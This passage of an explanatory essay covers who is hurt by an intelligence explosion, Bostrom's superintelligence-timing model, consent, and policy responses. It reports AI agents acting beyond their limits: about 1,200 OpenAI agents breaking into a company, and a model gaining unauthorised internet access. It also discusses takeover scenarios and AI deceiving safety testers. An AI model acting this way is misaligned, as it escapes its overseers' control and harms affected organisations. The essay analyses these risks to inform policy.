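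A smaller loss of control would affect people less equally. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together outside their intended limits and broke into one company, without causing a global disaster. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could form lasting networks outside their developers' computers. Organisations with poor security would probably suffer first, as they would in a wave of ordinary cyberattacks.

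### The dispute over all-or-nothing thinking

If a superintelligence will either kill everyone or solve every problem, it hardly matters who is prepared. Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes how this picture dominated his thinking, even though, if asked, he would have put the chance of a sudden, all-powerful superintelligence well below half. The other possibilities felt less real, and he rarely thought about them. Eventually his research on AI safety made him consider them in detail, and the first picture stopped dominating. He suspected that many people in AI safety had had a similar experience, but his only evidence was his own.

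MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the all-or-nothing view. They accept that a hostile superintelligence would make other preparations pointless, and that a helpful one could take over many tasks. They see little benefit in searching by hand for new drugs, for instance, if AI is about to do it far faster. But they think some dangers, such as humans seizing power, will arrive before any superintelligence can help with them.

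They also think some solutions are available only in advance. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but once one has taken the lead, it would have much less reason to agree. Alignment does not remove this problem, because an aligned system does what its developers or users intend, and they may not intend to help a village clinic or a laid-off accountant.

Even someone who thinks the extremes are likely has reason to prepare for the outcomes in between. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to everyone dying, 20% to a superintelligence that looks after everyone, and 20% to something else. Savings would be useless in the first case and unnecessary in the second, so her decision about whether to save should depend on the remaining 20%, where savings could keep her from losing her home. A government also has to consider that its choices might reduce the chance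 of everyone dying.

### Losing influence slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants. A company that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that replaces them with AI. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies may listen to them more than to voters. Decisions like these can each look sensible and still lead to a loss of control that nobody intended.

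The 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. The poorest people would reach that point first, while people with capital could live on it for longer. But people with capital might also let AI manage their investments and advise their politicians, and eventually approve decisions they no longer understood. In that case, preparation would delay their loss of influence but not prevent it.

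*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But millions of voters who were losing their incomes could elect a government that slowed AI down, if they acted while their votes still counted. A slow transition would give them time to do so. Kulveit and colleagues believe society can avoid these scenarios, but only with substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination.

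The forum post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is more pessimistic, even though it assumes a gradual transition, fairly kind superintelligences, property rights that survive in some form, and an agreement that protects the Earth. The author still guesses that most biological humans would die out 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 years very unrealistic.

The argument is that selection will favor digital minds that seek resources. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves. Some will care more than others about acquiring resources, and their copies will tend to care about it too. If these minds start with 1% of all resources and their holdings grow 10% a year faster than everyone else's, they will have half of everything after about 48 years. Once nobody can find unclaimed resources elsewhere, they will be tempted to take the Earth's. Ordinary humans would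 lose to these minds however much they had saved, unless they changed themselves enough to keep up.

The author is very uncertain, and concedes that superintelligences would probably see the danger and could agree to prevent it. They would have to agree early, since digital minds might go through thousands of years' worth of change in a year. The forecast therefore depends on the kinder superintelligences acting too late, and the author gives no strong reason to expect that. One reader replied that someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could not have foreseen their consequences, and that trying to plan so far ahead may do more harm than muddling through.

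The table shows how much being prepared would change who suffers in each of these outcomes. The entries are judgements, and some outcomes could happen together.

| Outcome | How much preparation matters | Who suffers most |
|---|---|---|
| Many more computer attacks | Much | Organisations that are slow to update, and people who depend on them |
| An engineered epidemic about as deadly as Covid | Much | Countries that get vaccines late, and people who cannot afford to stay at home |
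| An engineered epidemic that kills most people it infects | Much, if protective equipment is already in place | Nearly everyone without it |
| A limited loss of control | Much | Organisations with weak security |
| Gradual disempowerment | Much at first, little later | People who live on wages, then almost everyone |
| A small group seizes power | Little | People without a say, and the group's rivals |
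| Digital minds slowly outcompete humans | Little | Ordinary humans, whatever they own |
| A superintelligence kills everyone | Not at all | Everyone alike |
| A superintelligence looks after everyone | Not at all | Nobody |

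## Could the worst-off gain the most from a fast transition?

People who are old, sick or poor may have the most to gain from an early superintelligence, because they have little time to wait for it or little to lose if it goes wrong. Gordon Worley made a simple version of this argument around 2001, when he opposed delay because he thought an earlier Singularity would save lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, models the argument mathematically. His argument for speed came as a surprise because his book *Superintelligence* (2014) had persuaded many people to take the dangers of AI seriously.

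Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine the rest will die within decades. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once in an operation but will die fairly soon without one. He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player could put the gun down and live.

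### How much risk would be worth taking?

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will stop ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

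(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already have.

The limit is much lower if people live fewer years after a successful launch. If they got 60 years instead of 1,400, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If each of those years were twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 67%.

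Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. But the figure assumes a complete cure for ageing, and no treatment yet stops people from ageing. It also assumes that the cure arrives with the launch. Luuk's point about slow physical experiments applies here, since researchers can't learn in a month whether a drug keeps people alive for decades.

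### How long would it be worth waiting?

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of failure fall by a fixed percentage each year. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, s is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

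Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. The best delay is then about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year in Bostrom's model, and most of them would have survived a launch. Waiting longer would therefore lose more life than it saves.

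The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. Very fast research shortens the delay because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow research can shorten it too, because people would die waiting for little reduction in risk.

Bostrom then makes the people in his model more realistic by allowing that they may care less about the distant future. He reduces the value of each year of life by about 3% for every year before it arrives, which makes a life of 1,400 years worth less than twice as much as a life of 40. By his formulas, this discounting lowers the limit in the original choice between now and never from 97% to 44%.

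People may also be reluctant to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, although they would lose nothing on average. Bostrom allows for this with a standard function from health economics, in which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. He also assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which favours an earlier date. With all these changes, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following best delays:

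| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

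A launch can still be very dangerous after the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the launch still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The models also overstate the number of deaths during a short delay by about a factor of three. To give people 40 years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. The actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people's risk of death stays low for decades and then rises steeply. In the simple example, a yearly death rate of 1% would lengthen the best delay from nine years to about 17. The 97% limit doesn't change, since it depends only on how long people live on average.

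### The case for a short pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. After developers build the system but before they release it, researchers can examine it directly, limit what it can do, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out.

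Bostrom therefore summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years after the system is ready. In some, it is even best to hurry through the earlier stages so that this productive period comes sooner.

A pause is more useful if researchers can find out how dangerous the system is. Bostrom imagines a series of tests, and the system's chance of failing each one equals its true risk. That risk is unknown at the start and equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. By the first test, safety work has reduced the average estimate from 50% to 40%. Passing that test would lower the estimate to about 24%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 64%. It makes sense to launch early after several passes and to keep waiting after several failures.

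This works only if the test results can be trusted. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects that such tests are largely circular, because they assume that the system is not deceiving its testers.

Bostrom also warns that a clumsy pause might come too early to help, drive research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He stresses that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

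### Why the worst-off might prefer an earlier date

The best launch date depends on a person's yearly risk of death. In the simple example, where a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about four months for someone with a 10% chance of dying each year and about 17 years for someone with a 1% chance. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses almost nothing by waiting, because a successful launch would leave her yearly risk of death where it is now.

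Bostrom expects poor and unhappy people to prefer an earlier date as well, since they have less to lose from failure and more to gain from abundance. This matters less the more success extends life. Suppose success gives everyone the same good life for 60 years. Someone whose life is now half as good could accept a risk of failure of up to 67%, while someone whose life is already that good could accept only 33%. If success brings 1,400 years, the limits are 99% and 97%, so poverty makes hardly any difference.

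A prioritarian view gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. Bostrom thinks the worst-off should generally want an earlier launch, so he concludes that a prioritarian would choose an earlier date than someone who counts everybody equally.

It is less obvious how a prioritarian should weigh old people against young ones. An 80-year-old has few years ahead but has already had more than most. Bostrom doesn't think her past years weaken her claim. He imagines two people aged 10 and 20, both with a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old's claim does not seem stronger just because he has lived less time. But the example is less helpful for comparing a child who will die at 30 with a woman who has already reached 80, because their lifespans would differ so much.

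Some people think a life is complete at about 70. If they are right, the young have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one, and the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom suspects this view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have left, but it is weaker evidence that they want another thousand years.

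The link between poverty and a short life is also less reliable than Bostrom suggests. Within a country, poor people usually die younger. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016) found that the richest 1% of American men live almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%. But Bostrom's claim that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, seems to be wrong for some countries. A person of median age can expect roughly 50 more years in Niger but fewer than 40 in Japan. On lifespan alone, the person in Niger has more reason to wait, so her reason to prefer a fast transition would have to be her living conditions.

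### Who would get the extra years?

Bostrom's calculations assume that a successful launch gives the extra years to everyone alive. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country, or people who took part in the launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves such differences outside the scope of his paper. They could determine whether unprepared people benefit.

This illustration extends his first model but is not his own. Suppose only 10% of unprepared people get the treatment, and the others keep the 40 years they have. After a successful launch, the group's average would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. Launching raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 176 is more than 40, so the limit on x falls from 97% to 77%. If the treatment gives people 60 years instead of 1,400, the average after success is only 42 years, and the limit falls from 33% to about 5%.

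People who don't get the treatment might also lose years, for example because they can no longer earn a living. Suppose they have only 20 years left after a successful launch. If the treatment is worth 1,400 years, the limit is still about 75%. If it is worth 60 years, the group averages 24 years after a successful launch, so launching would shorten the group's average life even with no risk of extinction.

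| Who benefits from a successful launch | Highest worthwhile risk if treatment gives 1,400 years | Highest worthwhile risk if treatment gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% | 33% |
| 10% of the unprepared, while the rest keep 40 years | 77% | About 5% |
| 10% of the unprepared, while the rest drop to 20 years | About 75% | Never worthwhile |

The case for speed therefore depends on either enormous life extension or wide access. Even with enormous life extension, the 77% is less reassuring than it looks, because that average comes mostly from the one person in ten who lives for 1,400 years. The other nine face the same risk of extinction and get nothing in return. Someone who lives a day's walk from the nearest clinic could probably guess that she would be among the nine, and would then have good reason to refuse any risk.

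Discounting at 3% a year weakens the argument further, lowering the 77% limit to about 7%. If life expectancy for people without the treatment also falls to 20 years, launching is never worthwhile for the group, even though a tenth of them would live for 1,400 years.

Late access would do much less damage than no access. If a treatment worth 1,400 years reached everyone ten years late, about a fifth of people would die waiting in Bostrom's model, but the limit would still be 96%. Kurzweil's argument that new technologies become cheap is therefore more comforting about medicine than about ownership, as long as the treatment eventually reaches everyone. Covid vaccines are a discouraging precedent, because only about a third of people in low-income countries ever received a dose, partly because demand faded.

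### What the models leave out

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, and answered many of his critics there. One objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, so family ties might roughly cancel out. He thought AI could explain the world to people who already find much of it baffling. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had not done.

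Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would recognise themselves in the models. If they were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He is probably right about their reaction, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give the people who will die without the treatment.

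Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer lets readers absorb a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying would lengthen existing people's lives under certain assumptions. A critic on the forum predicted that people would quote the paper this way. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said that staying on message was not one of his strengths.

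Another critic compared two launches that are equally good under the first model, one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and one certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest another 1,400 years. The critic argued that hardly anyone would accept the second, and that the first seems even worse because humanity would probably not survive it. Bostrom replied that his limit shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He also suggested that killing people might be worse than allowing a risky technology, and noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

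Bostrom's reply about inequality is a problem for the case for speed. If unequal outcomes are bad in themselves, a successful launch that gives 1,400 years to a tenth of unprepared people is worse than it looks from their average lifespan.

Several critics complained that the models include no outcome worse than death. If a few people used superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently, their subjects might live in misery for a very long time. Counting those extra years as a benefit would then be a mistake, particularly for people who could not resist.

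Others questioned whether superintelligence is the only alternative to dying of old age. Medicine might slow ageing without it, or people might have their bodies frozen in the hope that later doctors could revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. He calculates that if researchers became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting just under ten years does now. But he notes that ageing research has been slow and hardly anyone chooses to be frozen.

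### Future generations

A person-affecting view ignores people who have not yet been born. Bostrom was once famous for the opposite approach. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that the future could contain so many people that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

Critics on the forum said that, under the person-affecting view, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethical theory. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture, and that it is worthwhile to work out what each part implies. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on another forum, goes further and opposes using a special framework for AI that people do not apply to housing,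 medicine or war.

Even moderate concern for future people can change the result. One reader suggested supposing that people alive today would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the simple example, they would then have reason to delay launch by almost 20 years instead of about nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. A fairly small sacrifice reduces the risk this much because life expectancy changes little around the best date.

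### Consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, which a surgeon seeks before operating. When a critic on the forum raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it, whoever ought to decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a surgeon who operated on a competent patient without asking would wrong her even if he had correctly calculated that surgery would lengthen her life.

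Superintelligence also differs from surgery because a heart patient can refuse an operation without affecting other patients, while nobody can decline superintelligence only for themselves.

In his 2025 paper, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would say no. An AI company offers a much larger benefit, but it puts billions of lives at risk without asking those people and without a reliable estimate of the probability.

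People would give different answers if asked. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for continued AI development, a limit Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new system separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

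Individual consent can't be the rule for projects that affect everyone. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, points out that if each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. But without a veto, some people will bear risks they never agreed to, which Hansson thinks should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

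In a 2003 paper, Hansson proposed a different test, under which it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for instance, but pedestrians also depend on ambulances and delivery vans. By this test, a launch that puts everyone at risk would be wrong if only some people could get the treatment. A herder who never receives it would bear the same risk of extinction as an investor in San Francisco but would get no comparable benefit.

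Majority rule can also harm people, because a healthy majority could vote to wait, and some sick people would then die before a treatment arrived. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group might find its own reasons to wait. Some philosophers would reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them, which counts in favour of waiting but would be little comfort to someone with a year to live.

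Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent if she would die before she could answer. That exception hardly applies to people who have never heard of superintelligence, because someone could explain the choice to most of them. But a transition that lasted a few months would probably end before many of them had learned enough to decide, so anyone who wants their consent would have to seek it before it begins.

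### What surveys and petitions show

In the countries where pollsters have asked, most people do not want to rush AI development. In January 2025, 60% of British adults told YouGov that they favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was provably safe and controllable. Only about 5% supported fast development without regulation.

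In October 2025 the institute also published a petition for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The requirement for public support is close to Häggström's demand for collective consent.

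Campaigners arranged all of this. The campaign group Control AI commissioned the British poll, and the Future of Life Institute chose the wording of the American one. Petitions attract people who already agree with them. More importantly, neither poll asked people to weigh a particular risk of extinction against a cure for ageing, so the results do not directly contradict Bostrom. Someone who wants superintelligence only once it is safe might accept a 5% risk, or none.

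People may want life extension less than Bostrom's models assume. In 2013 Pew asked American adults about treatments that would let people live to at least 120, and 56% said they would not want them for themselves. About two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would have access. The survey is old, and respondents may have pictured extra decades of frailty instead of youth, but it suggests that ordinary people were aware of the problem of access.

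These surveys cover two rich countries, and people who are offline cannot sign an online petition. There is therefore the least evidence about the people who Bostrom thinks would gain the most. In many of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, older and less educated adults were also less excited about AI than younger and better educated adults. This is consistent with Bostrom's view, because he notes that people may misjudge their own interests, disagree with him about the risks, or prefer a later transition for their grandchildren's sake. They may also expect other people to get the benefits.

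## What preparation would change the outcome, and for whom?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that preparing for an intelligence explosion is worthwhile even if an aligned superintelligence could solve whatever problems remained, partly because some dangers would arrive before it could help.

Some chances to act will also disappear early. Governments are now settling rules on autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones they build later. Early rules can last, as the main treaty on outer space has for nearly sixty years. Other preparations take years, even with good advice. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn enough to judge an AI's advice, and voters may have to wait for an election to remove a bad leader.

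MacAskill and Moorhouse also want countries to agree to share power before anyone knows who will win. They think the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, because in a vastly richer world a fifth would already give a country most of what it wants. But this reasoning helps Kenya less, which has almost no chance of winning to give up in exchange for a share. The United States and China could make a deal that was fair to each other and left everyone else out.

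Putting off preparation also relies on people being able to ask a superintelligence for help when they need it. People who are offline can't ask, and the superintelligence's owners may not let everyone use it. The most valuable measures for unprepared people are therefore those that work even if the people they protect have never heard of them.

### Visibility, steering and adaptation

Chan and colleagues want governments to see what happens inside AI companies, steer the research, and prepare for its effects. Companies would report in a standard form how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. They would also report how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help economists judge whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Independent inspectors could work inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator's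 inspectors do at power stations.

Governments would also have to decide in advance what should prompt them to act, because a series of modest advances might never seem urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 measures something slightly different, but it is some reason for governments to choose a trigger soon.

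Reporting could protect someone who has never heard of AI if her government gets the information and acts on it. The government of the country where the developers are based would usually get it first. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that countries share reports of incidents and early warning signs. With such sharing, Australia might not have had to learn of its Medicare breach through a public mailbox.

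To steer research, governments could set safety conditions for continuing it, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also pay for work that companies neglect, such as treatments for diseases of the poor. Chan and colleagues mention one method, an advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone supplies it. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines. Michael Kremer and colleagues reported in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so it is hard to say how many children would have got them without the commitment. But children did not need to know about the commitment to benefit from it. A similar promise for medicines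 that AI discovers would address the problem of access, on which much of the case for a fast transition depends.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI to respond faster and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. They suggest protecting people from their own governments by buying AI tools that help one branch of government check another, and by giving citizens and campaign groups AI good enough to detect and challenge abuses. Few unprepared people would use such tools themselves, but a legal-aid office could use them on behalf of thousands. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the powers to steer research, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

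### A share of the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. In their example, the company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company whose profits reached 2% of that would give away about $250 billion, or $30 per person on Earth. If the money went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $300, more than a quarter of their yearly income. If profits reached 20% of world output, the company would give away about $8 trillion, or nearly $1,000 per person on Earth.

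Such a promise costs a company almost nothing while huge profits are unlikely, but it becomes tempting to break if those profits arrive. In 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns and said anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, when the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the non-profit got a stake of about 26% instead. A windfall clause would therefore have to be very hard to change, and someone with no shares in the company would need the right to enforce it.

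A government could instead buy shares on behalf of its citizens. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Norwegians who have never bought a share benefit through public services. Alaska's fund pays a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025, but residents have to apply for it.

Public ownership suits countries that already have money. Niger would have to spend more than a year's output to buy $1,000 worth of shares for each of its people. Poor countries would therefore need somebody to give them shares. Any fund would help only as long as capital kept its value and courts protected foreign owners.

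Anthropic's proposals for the United States include capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Capital accounts give people investments of their own. Wage insurance typically covers part of the difference in pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, so it would do little for people who cannot find another job.

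### Help that starts automatically

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the American government send people money when unemployment rises quickly, without waiting for Congress. Payments would begin once the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous year. If unemployment had been steady at 4% and then rose by one point a month, the average would be 4.3% after one month and 5% after two. Payments would start in the second month, which might be soon enough for a family with three months' savings.

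Sahm designed the scheme for recessions, so it would need changes for AI. A rise in the unemployment rate triggers the payments, but that rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Legislators could add other triggers, such as a collapse in hiring. A few payments would not replace a wage that never came back, but an automatic scheme gives legislators time to design something permanent.

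Kenya has used this approach for people much poorer than most Americans. Its Hunger Safety Net Programme registered households in the dry north and opened bank accounts for many of them before they needed help. When satellite measurements of vegetation show a severe drought, the programme sends money to households that do not normally receive it. Herders don't have to apply or understand how the programme detects drought. A similar scheme could pay farmers and factory workers when the price of their country's main export collapses, though a poor government would need foreign money.

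Medical defences can also protect people who know nothing about them. An ultraviolet lamp in a classroom disinfects the air for every child, and a nurse can hand out masks from a national stockpile without explaining where the virus came from. But whoever owns a stockpile decides who gets it. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The World Health Organization has had about 35 million doses for emergencies anywhere in the world, and donor countries have only promised most of those.

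In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement intended to reduce this kind of inequality. Vaccine makers that take part would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of what they produce in a pandemic, at least half of it free. The agreement left the details to later negotiations. The United States, where several of the largest makers are based, was already leaving the WHO.

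Stockpiles and automatic payments also help in ordinary epidemics and recessions, so they are useful even if an intelligence explosion never happens. That makes them a better first purchase for a poor government than preparations that would help only in an intelligence explosion.

### Countries without frontier AI

Some countries without leading AI developers could still bargain with those that have them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. Together, these countries could ask for early warnings, access to the best models and a share of the gains in return for continued supplies. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so a threat to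 stop supplies might not be believable.

Countries with no part in the chip industry could pool their money to buy computing power or hire security specialists. Dozens of countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines through a joint fund since the late 1970s, at lower prices than most could negotiate alone. A shared office could also receive warnings like the one OpenAI sent to Australia, check them at any hour, and tell the hospitals or ministries concerned. This would cost each country little and protect people who did not know the office existed.

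Pooling is less useful when supply is short. In March 2021, African countries jointly ordered 220 million doses of a Covid vaccine, but regular monthly deliveries began only in August because richer countries had ordered first. If chips were similarly scarce, countries would have to reserve computing power before an intelligence explosion began.

### Slowing down

A slower transition would give everyone more time, including people with no other way to prepare. Employees of AI companies raised the idea in a letter in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take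 over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, getting companies in democracies to coordinate their pace, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now believed that "an extra year or two" of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom argues for a short pause late in development for similar reasons.

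Companies have since slowed down a little. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after one of them got unauthorised access to the internet, and that OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring new safeguards before each step.

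Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on better models, and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei would like the law to require every company to wait longer, possibly 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The effect of the wait depends on its length. If a company makes a new frontier model every 90 days and cannot start on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle only slightly, to 104 days, while a 90-day wait would double it to 180. If AI later cut the work to 10 days, the company would produce a model every 24 days with the short wait and every 100 days with the long one. The long wait would limit the company to about four models a year however fast its AI worked. This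 is the minimum generation time that Ord describes, set by law instead of by the length of a training run.

In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company could keep doing research with its older model during the wait. It could also make bigger improvements each time, or keep improving the same model after its initial training.

Some critics think these measures are too weak. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that mandatory risk reports would stop a company determined to get around them. He also says companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams. Amodei opposes even a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead and that companies can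 build AI safely.

The White House has opposed slowing down AI. In September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it. But the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading companies that month, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord encourages steps similar to his evaluators. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but the president could veto their bills.

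International agreement would be harder still. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a large lead could slow down by itself and promise its rivals a share of the benefits to discourage them from trying to overtake it. They admit that it would be very hard to make this promise credible.

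Another proposal is to start the explosion earlier. If researchers found the easy software improvements now, fewer would remain when AI takes over the work, so the loop would run out of computing power sooner and the fastest phase would be less extreme. This is a gamble for unprepared people, who would face a gentler change but have fewer years to get ready for it. In practice, starting early might also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary AI race.

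### What a year's delay would cost

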